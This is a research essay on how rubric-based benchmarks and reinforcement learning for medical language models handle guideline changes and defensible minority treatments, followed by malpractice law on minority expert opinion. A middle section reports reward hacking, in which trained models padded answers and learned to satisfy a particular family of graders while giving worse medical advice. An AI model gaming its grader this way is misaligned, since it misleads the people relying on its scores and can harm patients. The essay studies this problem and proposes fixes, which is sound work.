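Bergamaschi and colleagues also gave 200 cases to nine primary care physicians, and one physician wrote a plan for each case. Only 50.5 percent of the plans were adherent, though just 2 percent contained a major deviation. After the physicians saw a plan written by Gemini and could revise their own, adherence rose to 70 percent.

The result is similar to the concordance of around 55 percent found in earlier studies of ordinary care, but it compares doctors with a rubric more directly, because the same reference answers were used to define the standard and to grade the doctors' plans. It still isn't good evidence that the doctors knew better than the reference. They lost marks mostly for leaving out tests, first-line treatments or safety checks, not for choosing a different course, and the researchers didn't report asking them why.

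Bergamaschi and colleagues warn against taking the figure as a measure of competence. More than half of the cases needed hospital or specialist care, and a primary care physician would normally refer them. Adherence was 61 percent on ordinary clinic cases but only 30 percent on specialist ones. Doctors also write short notes, spread tests over several visits and avoid tests that seem unlikely to help. A language model can easily list every test and referral in the textbook.

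Bergamaschi and colleagues acknowledge that rubrics of this kind punish omissions more heavily than extra tests or referrals, so a long checklist can score well. In one case, a 45-year-old woman had signs of an underactive thyroid. Her physician ordered the main thyroid test and several others, and planned to wait for the results before treating her. The grader called this a minor deviation because the physician hadn't listed one hormone, free T4, by name. Gemini's plan also received a minor deviation, though it started a thyroid hormone, usually a lifelong treatment, before any blood test had confirmed the diagnosis. The physician adopted the missing test and rejected the early prescription, and the revised plan passed.

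The improvement to 70 percent is also hard to interpret. No group of doctors took a second look without AI, so some of the gain may come from the extra time. Longer plans may also have scored better without making patients any healthier.

### What models know about revised guidance

Models are often less accurate on current advice than on established advice. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces TempoMed-Bench, a test built from 721 differences between guideline editions. Each multiple-choice question offers the current recommendation, an outdated one, two wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5, a 2025 model, chose the current recommendation 71 percent of the time and the outdated one 15 percent.

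Accuracy declined gradually as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at a model's training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that older guidance is better represented in the training data because more authors have cited it. A model can therefore have a new recommendation in its training data and still answer with the one it replaced.

The models were much worse at recalling earlier editions of guidelines, with 25 to 54 percent of the accuracy they had on current advice. A model used to regrade old answers by the standards of their time, such as advice about peanuts from 2001, would therefore need to be given the old text. Search tools didn't reliably help, changing accuracy by between about −3 and +14 percent depending on the model and tool.

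Even a model that has text from an updated guideline may apply it incompletely. In the ChronoEvo test by Zeng and colleagues, models received the old recommendation and the relevant evidence from the updated guideline, then had to write the current recommendation. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognized the change in 98.0 percent of cases but fully incorporated it in only 77.9 percent.

Those failures range from trivial to dangerous. A separate measure rated 91.6 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers clinically correct, so at least 13.7 percent were correct without including everything in the revision. Two clinicians who reviewed 300 answers from a much smaller model found 144 incomplete, 61 of which were also clinically wrong. A rubric that requires every detail of a new recommendation would mark down all 144, including the 83 that were not clinically wrong.

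The smaller model kept outdated content most often when a guideline had changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation (10.7 percent of cases, compared with 3.0 percent when the guideline had added something). The American Heart Association's change on vasopressin was of the first kind. A model can easily miss a change of a few words, and a rubric writer probably can too.

### Criteria with dates and grades

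An obvious remedy is to record the source of every criterion. Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) propose this for the rewards that train medical models in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*. They argue that HealthBench relies too much on expert opinion, which can build in regional bias and individual clinicians' habits. They are especially concerned about African health systems, where diseases and resources differ. Under their plan, developers would link each criterion to a specific guideline version and weight it by the quality of the evidence. The plan also includes "contextual override logic", which would presumably let a grader set a criterion aside when it doesn't fit the patient. They have not tested the plan.

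Linking rubric criteria to specific versions of the guidance would fix the problem of outdated criteria fairly well, and the comparison of BMJ editions shows that software can do much of the work of finding changes. Linking criteria to regional editions would also let the grader use British advice for a British patient, as long as the question says where the patient lives.

Weighting by evidence would help with some convention criteria before the guidance changes. In the four-line rubric on cardiac arrest, suppose the weak grade reduced the vasopressin line from 8 points to 2. An answer that advised against the drug but got everything else right would still lose points for a defensible choice, but it would score 10/12, or 0.83, instead of 0.56.

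Under the same rule, the beta-blocker line would keep its full weight, because the American recommendation is Class 1, Level A. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) includes 395 reversed medical practices, each with the grade it appeared to have before the reversal, as examples of strongly graded claims that turned out to be false. The list comes from the survey by Herrera-Perez and colleagues and shares its weaknesses, but a high grade clearly doesn't guarantee that a recommendation will last.

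*GAPS* puts part of the proposal into practice. It fixes a body of evidence around one American lung cancer guideline and uses software to write 92 questions and 1,691 criteria from it, with citations. It sorts the positive criteria into must-have, should-have and nice-to-have, so missing a minor point matters less. Because the evidence is fixed, other researchers can reproduce the scores, but someone has to rebuild the collection when the field changes.

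*GAPS* also includes seven questions on which the evidence is sparse or conflicting. GPT-5 averaged 0.45 on these, compared with 0.72 on factual questions. *GAPS* attributes the drop to weak reasoning under uncertainty. That may be right, but a rubric that accepts only one course where the evidence supports several would also lower scores. The benchmark leaves out cases that its collected evidence doesn't support at all, which makes its criteria easier to defend but means it can't test answers based on newer studies.

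*EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) bases its criteria on 50 Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. An AI agent searches the medical literature to answer a question about a treatment, and the rubric gives points for how well the answer states both the direction and the certainty of the evidence. The answer keeps the main points for certainty if its rating is within one level of the review's. It loses 3 points if it rates the certainty more than one level above the review's or presents the effect as proven. This is a better way to grade a recommendation like the one on vasopressin, because much of the right answer is that the effect is uncertain.

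Such criteria also reveal a common fault, which is misstating how certain the evidence is. The four agents in the study rarely got the direction of an effect wrong when they could find the review, but 19 to 33 percent of their answers did not earn the point for matching their wording to that certainty. Most of those answers were too confident. Gumus wrote the rubrics alone, and physicians were still reviewing them when the paper appeared in late November 2026.

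A precise citation doesn't settle how to apply the evidence to a patient. Zhao and colleagues' benchmark links medical criteria to passages in dated sources, and an automated check flags criteria whose evidence is insufficient or doesn't fit the case. This check could catch a criterion requiring more furosemide for the 87-year-old whose swelling probably came from another drug. But when three physicians graded answers for the study, using criteria that had all passed the benchmark's source checks, they agreed least on whether the answers had applied the evidence correctly.

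### Answers ahead of the newest edition

A panel can revise its advice only after new evidence appears. Until the panel does so, a rubric tied to the current edition penalizes answers that new trials support, as with early peanut introduction in 2015 and beta-blockers today.

Version links don't shorten this delay, and they may make an outdated criterion more convincing, because an auditor who checks it will find a current guideline, an exact quotation and a high grade. Mutisya and colleagues also want to add feedback from patient outcomes as it arrives, which could shorten the delay for the same reason as the outcome-based grading Kaul and Khurshid propose.

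A more modest repair is to record in each criterion when the panel stopped collecting evidence, so that a grader can tell whether an answer relies on evidence the panel never saw. A beta-blocker criterion could then read: "Recommends a beta-blocker, or withholds it on the basis of a large randomized trial or pooled analysis that appeared after the guideline's evidence cutoff and included patients like this one." The reasoned answer for the 62-year-old man would pass, but the same answer for a man with an ejection fraction of 35 percent would fail because the recent trials did not enroll such patients.

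The grader would need to look up the trial, since a model could invent one or cite a study of the wrong patients. EvidenceAgentBench already uses software to compare the sources an answer cites with those the agent retrieved. It also runs some tests with the search tools limited to studies published before a given date, which would help a developer judge an answer by the evidence available at that date. The limit isn't perfect, because some records have the wrong date and a model may draw on later findings from its training data.

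This exception covers only departures that rest on new trials. It wouldn't help the woman with pancreatitis, whose doctors had mostly case reports and older studies to go on, or a doctor who reads the same mammography evidence as a panel and weighs the harms differently. It should also stop applying to a trial once the panel has considered it. If the next American guideline reviews the beta-blocker trials and still recommends the drug for everyone, an answer that withholds it will no longer rest on evidence the panel lacked. The answer may still be defensible, but its author will have to explain why the panel's reading of those trials is wrong.

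## Training a model on consensus rubrics

When a rubric supplies the reward in training, penalizing a defensible answer for departing from guidance makes the model less likely to answer that way again. The strength of this effect can depend little on how many points the answer loses.

### How a deduction changes the model

Gunjal and colleagues trained their models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and so did most of the researchers whose work follows. For each question, the policy writes a group of answers, usually between 4 and 16. The grader scores each answer *i* against the rubric, which gives a reward *R*. The training software then subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation σ to get the answer's advantage:

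$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma}$$

If the advantage is positive, the software adjusts the model to make every word of that answer a little more likely, and if it is negative, a little less likely. The direction depends on whether the answer scores better than the model's other answers to the same question, not on whether it is good in itself.

In the case of the 62-year-old man with a normal ejection fraction after a heart attack, a reasoned answer withholding the beta-blocker scored 0.52 on the rubric. If the policy writes that answer and three conventional ones that each score 1.0, the mean is 0.88 and the standard deviation is 0.208. Each conventional answer then has an advantage of 0.12/0.208, or +0.58, and the answer withholding the beta-blocker has an advantage of −0.36/0.208, or −1.73.

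The advantage applies to the whole answer, so the dissenting answer's sound advice on statins also becomes slightly less likely. Over many groups, the effect on statin advice should mostly cancel out because high-scoring answers recommend statins too, but withholding the beta-blocker lowers the reward every time.

### Why a smaller penalty may not help

An obvious way to protect the dissenting answer is to give the contested criterion less weight. But suppose the answer loses an amount *d* and the other three still tie at 1. The mean is then 1 − *d*/4, so the conventional answers are *d*/4 above it and the dissenting one is 3*d*/4 below. The standard deviation is √3·*d*/4, and *d* cancels:

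$$\frac{d/4}{\sqrt{3}\,d/4} = 0.58 \qquad\qquad \frac{-3d/4}{\sqrt{3}\,d/4} = -1.73$$

A deduction of one point therefore has the same effect on the model as a deduction of thirteen. *ConRub-Med* uses the sample standard deviation instead, which gives +0.50 and −1.50, but *d* still cancels.

Training penalizes a single dissenting answer more heavily in a larger group. By the first formula, the answer's advantage is −2.65 in a group of 8 and −3.87 in a group of 16. If a group contains no dissenting answer, training has none to penalize or reinforce, so a later change to the rubric can't restore an answer that the model has stopped producing.

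Real groups are less clear-cut because their answers differ in many ways. In the next table, two of the conventional answers have ordinary omissions. The lighter rubric removes the 6-point penalty for advising against a beta-blocker and reduces the value of the criterion that requires one from 7 points to 1.

| Answer | Original score | Advantage | Lighter score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
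| Conventional and complete | 27/27 | +1.34 | 21/21 | +1.14 |
| Conventional, omits rehabilitation | 22/27 | +0.27 | 16/21 | −0.61 |
| Conventional, omits the statin | 20/27 | −0.16 | 14/21 | −1.31 |
| Withholds the beta-blocker, with a sound reason | 14/27 | −1.45 | 20/21 | +0.79 |

Training on the original rubric discourages the reasoned answer more than any other, but training on the version with the lighter weight encourages it, because forgetting a statin then loses many more points than withholding a beta-blocker.

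That protection probably weakens as training goes on. Once a model has learned to mention statins and rehabilitation every time, its answers may differ only on the contested criterion. *ConRub-Med* provides some indirect evidence for this. The share of groups in which all eight answers had the same reward rose from 2.8 percent in the first pass through the training questions to 7.7 percent in the third, and most of those ties were at full marks. Groups in which a single dissenting answer prevented a tie presumably became more common too, as long as the model still produced dissenting answers.

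A developer who wants a rubric line with a small weight to have only a small effect on training could leave out the division by the standard deviation. The developer could also skip groups whose rewards barely differ, as the medical training system InfiMed-ORBIT does, according to *ConRub-Med*. Deleting the contested lines is simpler. Training then pushes the model toward neither treatment, but badly reasoned answers also go uncorrected, as they do when the lines are deleted from a benchmark.

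### How minority views drop out before training begins

The calculation treats the rubric as fixed. Developers who need rubrics for thousands of questions have to decide whose judgment the rubrics should reflect, and they usually look for criteria that experts agree on.

In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with 7,034 medical questions from public collections of chatbot conversations. Each question had two answers, and three physicians independently chose the better one. They were unanimous on 55.2 percent of the pairs and split two to one on the rest, where the majority decided. GPT-5.1 then drafted a rubric that favored the winning answer. One physician suggested changes, another checked them, and the two had to agree before a rubric was final.

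In about 3,150 cases, one of the three physicians preferred the answer that lost. The drafting model received both answers and the majority's choice, but no record of the dissent. Many of the split votes were probably about clarity or length, as in the HealthBench grading data, so the 45 percent rate probably overstates how often physicians disagreed about the medicine. A reviewing physician could also still remove an unfair line from the rubric. But the procedure discards the minority vote whether it reflects a medical opinion or a lapse of attention.

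Lyu and colleagues then condensed the rubrics into 119 reusable principles, sorted by urgency, degree of uncertainty, who is asking and type of task. One principle is that when only an examination or a test could settle a question, the answer should make this limit clear, avoid a definite diagnosis or dose, and include a low-risk way to find out more.

A principle this general may penalize minority answers less than the rubrics it came from, because it doesn't name a treatment. An answer that withheld the beta-blocker could easily satisfy it. However, GPT-5.1 also used the principles to write specific criteria for 16,872 further questions, without a physician writing or approving each one. If it turned a general principle about long-term care into "recommends a beta-blocker", the reward would again favor the conventional treatment.

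*ConRub-Med* looks for agreement among language models instead. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each propose 20 to 30 criteria for a question, and a fourth model groups those that mean the same thing. *ConRub-Med* keeps only the criteria that all three proposed, up to ten per question, and adds two general ones on factual correctness and appropriateness.

Requiring all three models to agree on a criterion strongly favors standard criteria. Suppose each model has a 90 percent chance of proposing a standard criterion and a 30 percent chance of proposing a less common but valid one, such as one that accepts a reasoned decision not to prescribe. If the models choose independently, the standard criterion is kept 73 percent of the time and the less common one less than 3 percent. *ConRub-Med* acknowledges that the rule can exclude useful criteria that only one or two models identified,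 and that all three models may share an error.

The consensus rule also has benefits. Two medical experts who did not know the source of the criteria each rated 99.3 percent of the consensus criteria as clinically relevant, compared with about 86 percent of those from a single model. A policy trained on consensus criteria scored 32.7 on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, while policies trained on one model's criteria scored between 23.6 and 26.0. Dropping the rule to protect unusual answers would probably let in many irrelevant criteria.

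### Extra content and contrary advice

*ConRub-Med* can credit valid points that its reference answers leave out. The prompt for proposing criteria requests some that the reference answer fails. In a later audit, the reviewing model is instructed not to treat such a criterion as bad, since the reference may have missed a valid supplementary point. If a reference answer recommended the right drugs but omitted rehabilitation, a criterion on rehabilitation could survive the audit, and a more complete answer would earn credit for it.

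The procedure makes no such allowance for an answer that contradicts the reference. Before the audit, the reviewing model checks for criteria that conflict with the reference answer, and it rejects the question if the conflict is serious. If the reference answer prescribed a beta-blocker, a criterion that accepted withholding it could be flagged at this step. The procedure can therefore allow for good answers that add to the reference, but it is much less likely to allow for good answers that recommend something else.

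The scoring adds to the problem because it can discourage the model from explaining why it left out a standard treatment. Most rubric rewards treat a criterion as met or not met, but *ConRub-Med* gives 1 point for correct content, 0 for missing content and −1 for wrong content, then averages over the criteria. This is sensible in general, because stating a false dose is worse than leaving the dose out. But under the grader's instructions, naming the opposite of the right answer counts as wrong. An answer that met eleven of twelve criteria and never mentioned beta-blockers would score 11/12, or 0.92. If it also explained why the man didn't need a beta-blocker, it would probably score 10/12, or 0.83.

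### Criteria written with knowledge of the outcome

A reward based on what happened to patients might escape convention, as Kaul and Khurshid hope. *CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar reward from a public database of American hospital records. It splits each hospital stay at a random point, usually near the middle. The model being trained is given only the record before the split and must answer a question about diagnosis, treatment, procedures or uncertainty. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, is also given the record after the split and uses it to write the question, a reference answer and the rubric.

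This would have helped in the case of the 87-year-old whose team stopped her diltiazem and cut her furosemide. A rubric writer who had read the rest of her record would have known the team's unusual plan worked and had good reason to reward it.

But a patient's record, like a doctor's own experience, shows the result of only one course of treatment. Nagar and colleagues also left out patients who died or returned to hospital within two years, so that the rubrics would reflect successful care. The remaining records therefore mostly show patients who did well on the treatment their doctors chose. Since doctors usually choose conventional treatment, rubrics based on those records will usually favor it too, and the apparently good outcomes will seem to justify that preference.

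Knowledge of the outcome can also make a rubric unfair. Nagar and colleagues told the rubric writer never to mention later events, but found that a small number of criteria still quoted one, which could penalize "an entirely reasonable past-only answer". For example, a patient might have mild abdominal pain on Monday, then get much worse on Tuesday and have a scan that finds an abscess. A criterion that required the scan on Monday would fail a doctor who sensibly planned to examine the patient again in the morning. Training on that criterion would teach the model to order scans that most similar patients don't need. Regrading early peanut advice by the LEAP trial's results would be the same mistake.

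The problem is harder to detect when a criterion doesn't mention Tuesday's scan but still gives ten points for suspecting an abscess, because the rubric writer knew there was one. The policy can meet this criterion using Monday's information, so the criterion passes the rule, but ten points is far more than Monday's evidence justified.

Four physicians reviewed a sample of the rubrics. They accepted 89 percent of the criteria as relevant but kept only 27 of the 71 that deducted points. The sample of deductions is small, and the physicians may have rejected many of them for reasons unrelated to minority opinion. Still, the result suggests that developers should check deductions first.

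The physicians also disagreed about what a good answer looks like. Two were orthopedic surgeons reviewing spine cases, and two were family doctors reviewing cases involving obesity. One surgeon wanted the model to list every possibility because "missing something is medical negligence". One family doctor wanted the answer first and only the most important tests, because hospitals have limited resources. Nagar and colleagues accept both views as coherent.

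Surgeons nevertheless preferred the trained model's answers to GPT-5's in 85.6 percent of comparisons, while family doctors did so in 48 percent. Part of that gap may come from the different cases the two groups judged. The model's answers averaged about 8,300 characters, compared with 3,000 for GPT-5, and Nagar and colleagues attribute the length to a reward that favored exhaustive lists. That reward had in effect settled a reasonable disagreement between specialties in the surgeons' favor, without anyone deciding that it should.

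### What the benchmark scores can't reveal

All three systems raised HealthBench scores. The first two rows of the table use HealthBench-Hard and the last uses the full benchmark, so the rows aren't directly comparable.

| System | How it chooses criteria | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Physicians edit rubrics that favor the majority's choice | Qwen3-4B | 5.2 | 22.9 |
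| *ConRub-Med* | Three language models must all propose each one | Qwen3-4B | 6.3 | 39.0 |
| Nagar and colleagues | A model writes them after reading the patient's later record | Qwen3-8B | 36.4 | 41.5 |

Neither these papers nor the reward hacking studies discussed below test whether rubric training makes a model stop giving valid minority answers. HealthBench scores can't show whether it does, because HealthBench's criteria also mostly follow convention. A model that stopped giving the answers those criteria penalize would score higher, whether or not those answers were valid.

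*ConRub-Med* also trained a larger model, Qwen3-32B. Its HealthBench-Hard score rose from 9.5 to 33.2, but its scores fell on three of five other medical tests, in one case from 22.4 to 17.6. A large gain on rubrics therefore needn't reflect a general gain in medical ability. The five other tests can't show whether the model still recognizes a second defensible answer, because they have only one accepted answer per question.

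Nagar and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-8B with rubrics and another to imitate the reference answers directly. On their own benchmark, rubric training raised the model's score from 75.3 to 78.0 percent, while imitation lowered it to 52.4 percent. The imitating model tended to give one short recommendation and leave out everything else. A rubric lets a model reach the required points in its own way, so any narrowing of its answers should be limited to what the criteria require or forbid. It is unknown whether the narrowing spreads further, for example into a general habit of siding with guidelines.

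### The case for training on convention anyway

A developer could accept all of this and still prefer consensus rubrics, because most departures by a weak policy are mistakes. One family doctor who reviewed Nagar and colleagues' trained model noted that in 14 cases it had described a 45-year-old man with a heart attack, although the actual patients were women in their seventies. Other physician comments describe emergency heart treatments that nothing in the record supported. If nine in ten of a model's departures are like this, training that suppresses all of them will usually help patients, by the same reasoning as the earlier break-even calculation.

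This argument is strong for the small models in these experiments, but gets weaker as models improve. A rubric that penalizes good and bad departures equally also doesn't train the model to tell them apart. A developer may therefore want strict criteria early in training and more permissive ones later, but by then the model may have stopped producing the answers that the permissive criteria were meant to reward.

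The other argument for strictness is that models exploit loose rubrics. For example, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on a public set of medical rubrics, adding up the points for each criterion in the usual way, and tested it on HealthBench. Coverage, the ordinary score on criteria written for each conversation, rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness, the score on physicians' consensus criteria not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

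One user wrote only "My baby has a fever". The trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that advice to seek care not be buried in a long text. Two other language models compared the trained and untrained models' answers without seeing any rubric. One chose the untrained model's answer in about two-thirds of pairs, and the other did so in 94 percent.

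The paper attributes the problem to adding up points across rubric items. It measures how edits to the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases changed the reward. Naming one additional specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Adding a needless high-risk test did not lower the reward, and deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, no more than the change from a harmless rewording. A model can therefore miss the decision that matters and recover the points by adding easy items. Shortening the trained model's answers by 42 percent did not restore appropriateness, so length alone does not explain the problem.

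*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result with a different model. After the model was trained on rubric coverage, its answers to medical questions beat the untrained model's only 10.6 percent of the time.

The rubrics in these experiments were ordinary, and the model gained by padding its answers rather than by dissenting, so the results don't directly show that accepting a second treatment invites exploitation. But *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also reports that, before training, a grader from the same family as the one used in training passed answers that a stronger, unrelated grader failed on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria. After training, it did so on nearly half. The model had apparently become better at satisfying that family of graders without getting better at medicine. If a criterion accepts withholding a beta-blocker "with a sound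 reason", a model could likewise learn to write reasons that merely sound good.

This is another reason to give permissive criteria hard conditions, such as an ejection fraction of at least 50 percent. Vague criteria would probably work less well. When Gunjal and colleagues trained a model using the same generic list for every question, with lines such as "response is concise", it did worse than a model trained with rubrics written for each question.

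### Repairs for reward hacking that could hurt minority answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* addresses this by sorting the criteria into two to five groups and giving points for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. An answer also loses a group's points if it makes an error listed for that group, such as delaying urgent care. Extra advice can therefore no longer make up for a missing decision in the same group. Compared with ordinary rubric training, this method raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 36.8 and coverage to 35.0, but appropriateness remained below the untrained model's 54.1.

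All-or-nothing groups can, however, penalize a minority answer heavily. Suppose the antiplatelet, statin and beta-blocker lines for the 62-year-old form one group and rehabilitation forms another. The paper's formula adds up the weights of all the lines in a group, including deductions, so the medication group is worth 28 points and rehabilitation 5. The reasoned answer fails the medication group because of the beta-blocker and scores 5/33, or 0.15, instead of 0.52. The dangerous answer, which omits the antiplatelet drugs, also scores 0.15. The original rubric wrongly scored the dangerous answer above the reasoned one, and grouping corrects this only by giving both the same low score.

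A model rewrites each group of rubric lines as a single description, which the grader judges as a whole, so the grader might excuse one well-explained departure from the standard of care. It is safer to reword the contested line so that either treatment meets it before grouping it with the others.

Ryu and colleagues' fix combines coverage with precision, the share of an answer's sentences that are both correct and necessary, in a single reward. With this reward, the trained model beat the untrained one 68.0 percent of the time instead of 10.6 percent, and covered about as many criteria. But the grader counts a sentence as necessary only if it matches the rubric. If the only relevant criterion is "recommends a beta-blocker", three sentences on why this patient doesn't need one may match nothing. In an answer whose other ten sentences all count, those three would cut precision from 100 to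 77 percent. The reward would then favor leaving out the explanation that makes the answer's departure from the rubric defensible.

### An experiment that would measure the loss

Testing whether rubric training removes valid minority answers would require questions with more than one defensible answer. A panel from several countries could choose 200, including the beta-blocker case and the 42-year-old asking about mammograms. Each would have a matched control in which the same departure is wrong, such as withholding the beta-blocker at an ejection fraction of 35 percent. Without controls, researchers couldn't distinguish a model that keeps good minority answers from one that departs from guidelines at random.

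They would then train copies of one model on the same material, changing only the contested criteria. One copy would train on the criteria as written, another with them deleted, and a third on criteria that accept either course under stated conditions. They would keep half of the contested questions out of training to test whether the effect spreads to new topics. Each copy would answer every question 50 times before and after training, and physicians who didn't know which copy wrote an answer would check a sample of the classifications. The figures below are invented to show how to read the result.

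| Model | Reasoned departures on contested questions | Wrong departures on controls |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 12% |
| Criteria as written | 2% | 3% |
| Contested lines deleted | 9% | 10% |
| Either course accepted, with conditions | 9% | 4% |

With these figures, ordinary rubric training would remove most good departures along with the bad ones, while the conditional criteria would keep the good ones and let few mistakes through. If the last row showed 11 percent on the controls instead of 4, defenders of strict criteria would be right that permissive criteria let mistakes through. If the second row showed 9 percent on contested questions, the problem would be much smaller than the advantage calculation suggests.

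The researchers should also ask each copy directly for the best case against the usual treatment. If a copy can still make that case, only its default advice has changed, and a doctor could get the alternative by asking. Losing that ability would be more serious, because asking would no longer help.

None of this would be especially expensive. *ConRub-Med* trained its 4-billion-parameter model on a single machine with eight processors, and Lyu and colleagues paid about $15,000 for 632 hours of physicians' time. Developers could spend even less by starting with records they already have. The training logs in *ConRub-Med* include the grader's verdict on each criterion and the advantage of each answer. Where the logs also keep the text, researchers could pick out the contested criteria and count how often the model gave a reasoned departure in the first and last passes through the questions.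 A decline wouldn't prove that the contested criteria caused it, but without a decline the full experiment would be less urgent.

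## Crediting minority expert opinion: malpractice law and the script concordance test

A developer who wants rubrics to avoid penalizing valid minority answers has to decide how much expert support an answer needs. Courts make much the same decision when a patient sues a doctor for doing something other doctors would not have done, and medical schools make it when they test students on questions on which specialists disagree.

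### The English rule and its limit

The English rule comes from a 1957 case about electroconvulsive therapy, in which doctors pass a current through the brain to cause a seizure. A patient named Bolam fractured his pelvis during treatment. He sued because the doctor had not given him a muscle relaxant, restrained him or warned him of the risks, according to MDDUS's *Not the man on the Clapham omnibus*. The judge told the jury that a doctor isn't negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors skilled in that field accepts as proper. The jury found for the hospital.

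Under the Bolam test, the responsible body of medical opinion doesn't have to be a majority. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, later held that a judge can't find a doctor negligent just because the judge prefers another body of opinion. *Luc Jones v Taunton and Somerset NHS Foundation Trust* quotes the House of Lords' reason, which is that in matters of professional judgment there is "seldom any one answer exclusive of all others". The Supreme Court of Appeal of South Africa took the same view in 2014, noting that experts can hold opposite opinions and support each with logic.

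The weakness of the test is that a group of respected doctors can agree on something unreasonable. The House of Lords addressed this problem in Bolitho (1997). A child in hospital had trouble breathing and went into cardiac arrest after a doctor was called but didn't come. The doctor admitted she should have come, but said she would not have inserted a breathing tube if she had. The case therefore depended on whether not inserting the tube would have been proper care, and experts disagreed.

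The hospital won, but the judges added a condition to the Bolam test. Expert support counts only if the opinion has a logical basis, which in most cases means that the experts have weighed the risks against the benefits. isurv's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* quotes Lord Browne-Wilkinson's explanation that a doctor can be liable despite expert support if the judge isn't satisfied that the opinion is reasonable or responsible. Judges rarely reject expert opinion on this ground, since support from distinguished experts usually shows that a view is reasonable.

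### Choosing a treatment and informing the patient

English law treats the choice of a treatment differently from the duty to tell the patient about it. The UK Supreme Court's *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) concerned Neil McCulloch, a 39-year-old who had twice been admitted to a Scottish hospital with chest pain. A cardiologist didn't offer him an anti-inflammatory drug such as ibuprofen, because he had no pain when she saw him and it wasn't clear that he had pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart. He died the day after he went home. His family argued that she should at least have told him about the drug.

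Since the 2015 case Montgomery, the courts have decided which risks and reasonable alternatives a doctor must disclose, regardless of the profession's usual practice. But the judges in McCulloch held that the Bolam test still determines which alternatives are reasonable. In their example, a diagnosis has ten possible treatments, each with responsible support. If a doctor judges that only four are suitable, and a responsible body of opinion agrees, she must tell the patient about those four, and about having no treatment if that is reasonable, but she need not mention the other six. The family lost because responsible experts shared the cardiologist's view of the drug.

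For the 42-year-old who asked about mammograms, English law provides a basis for requiring an answer to describe the reasonable options, but not for requiring a particular schedule. The judges also accepted that a doctor can tell a patient too much, so a rubric that required every schedule from every guideline body would go beyond the legal duty.

### How many doctors make a school of thought

American courts developed a similar defense, called the two schools of thought doctrine, but disagreed about how many doctors a school needs. *Jones v. Chidester* (1992), decided by the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania, concerned leg surgery that Billy Jones had in 1979. The surgeon used a tourniquet to keep blood out of the area, releasing it at intervals, and Jones was left with nerve damage and a foot he couldn't lift properly. The surgeon's experts called the technique acceptable, and Jones's experts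 disagreed.

The trial judge told the jury that the surgeon wasn't liable if a "reputable and respected body of medical experts" supported what he did. The jury found for the surgeon, and Jones appealed, arguing that a "considerable number" of doctors had to support the technique. Pennsylvania's precedents contained both phrases, sometimes in the same opinion. Arizona, Florida and Washington required only a "respectable minority".

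The court sided with Jones and ordered a new trial. It reasoned that because the doctrine is a complete defense, the support of a small minority isn't enough. A school of thought needs the support of a considerable number of recognized and respected professionals in the field, though not necessarily a majority. The doctor has to prove that the school exists by calling an expert who gives factual reasons for believing that enough colleagues agree.

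The court declined to say how many doctors would be "considerable", or even whether it meant a number or a share. In a specialty of 20,000 doctors, a view held by 5 percent has 1,000 supporters, which might be a considerable number even though it is a small share. Justice Zappala also thought the judge, not the jury, should decide whether two schools of thought exist.

Both versions of the doctrine have a drawback. If the support of any respectable minority is enough, a careless doctor can probably find a few reputable friends to testify. If the minority must be large, the doctrine doesn't protect a well-informed doctor who changes practice early until enough colleagues follow. In *Gala v. Hamilton* (1998), the same court described the doctrine as an effort not to inhibit legitimate minority treatment, but the court's requirement that enough doctors support a treatment limits how far the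 doctrine can achieve that aim.

### The restatement of 2024

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of the law called restatements, which courts often follow but don't have to. In May 2024 the institute's members approved the first restatement devoted to medical malpractice. That restatement defines a doctor's care as reasonable if comparable practitioners would consider it competent in that situation.

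The older malpractice standard in many states was custom, meaning what doctors usually do. Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, argues that custom puts doctors at legal risk when they adopt a scientifically defensible innovation early, and protects those who keep using an obsolete treatment because everyone else does. University physicians had told Peters that it was safer to "stay in the pack" than to abandon discredited practices. Peters advised the drafters and favors the change, but also shows that it is smaller than it looks, since by 2000 about 40 percent of states already judged doctors by what a reasonable physician would do.

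Under the new definition, usual practice is still evidence of competent care, but a jury can find that it falls short. Kaye and Appelbaum (2025), in *Medical Malpractice*, explain that medical literature and guidelines can count as evidence even before ordinary practice reflects them. That would help a doctor who relied on the LEAP trial in the spring of 2015, when the guidelines did not yet reflect its findings.

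The restatement's rule on guidelines is deliberately lopsided. Evidence that a doctor followed a relevant and authoritative guideline can be enough for a jury to find that the care was acceptable, but departing from one isn't enough on its own to show negligence. Mark Hall, one of the three scholars who drafted the restatement, illustrates this with mammograms in *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively* (2026).

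Following the US Preventive Services Task Force's guideline, a doctor tells a low-risk woman that she doesn't need a mammogram every year. Twenty months after her last one, she learns that she has stage 3 breast cancer. If she sues with an expert who prefers yearly screening, the doctor can cite the guideline in defense without calling an expert on the standard of care. But her case fails if she has no expert and relies only on the American Cancer Society's advice in favor of yearly mammograms.

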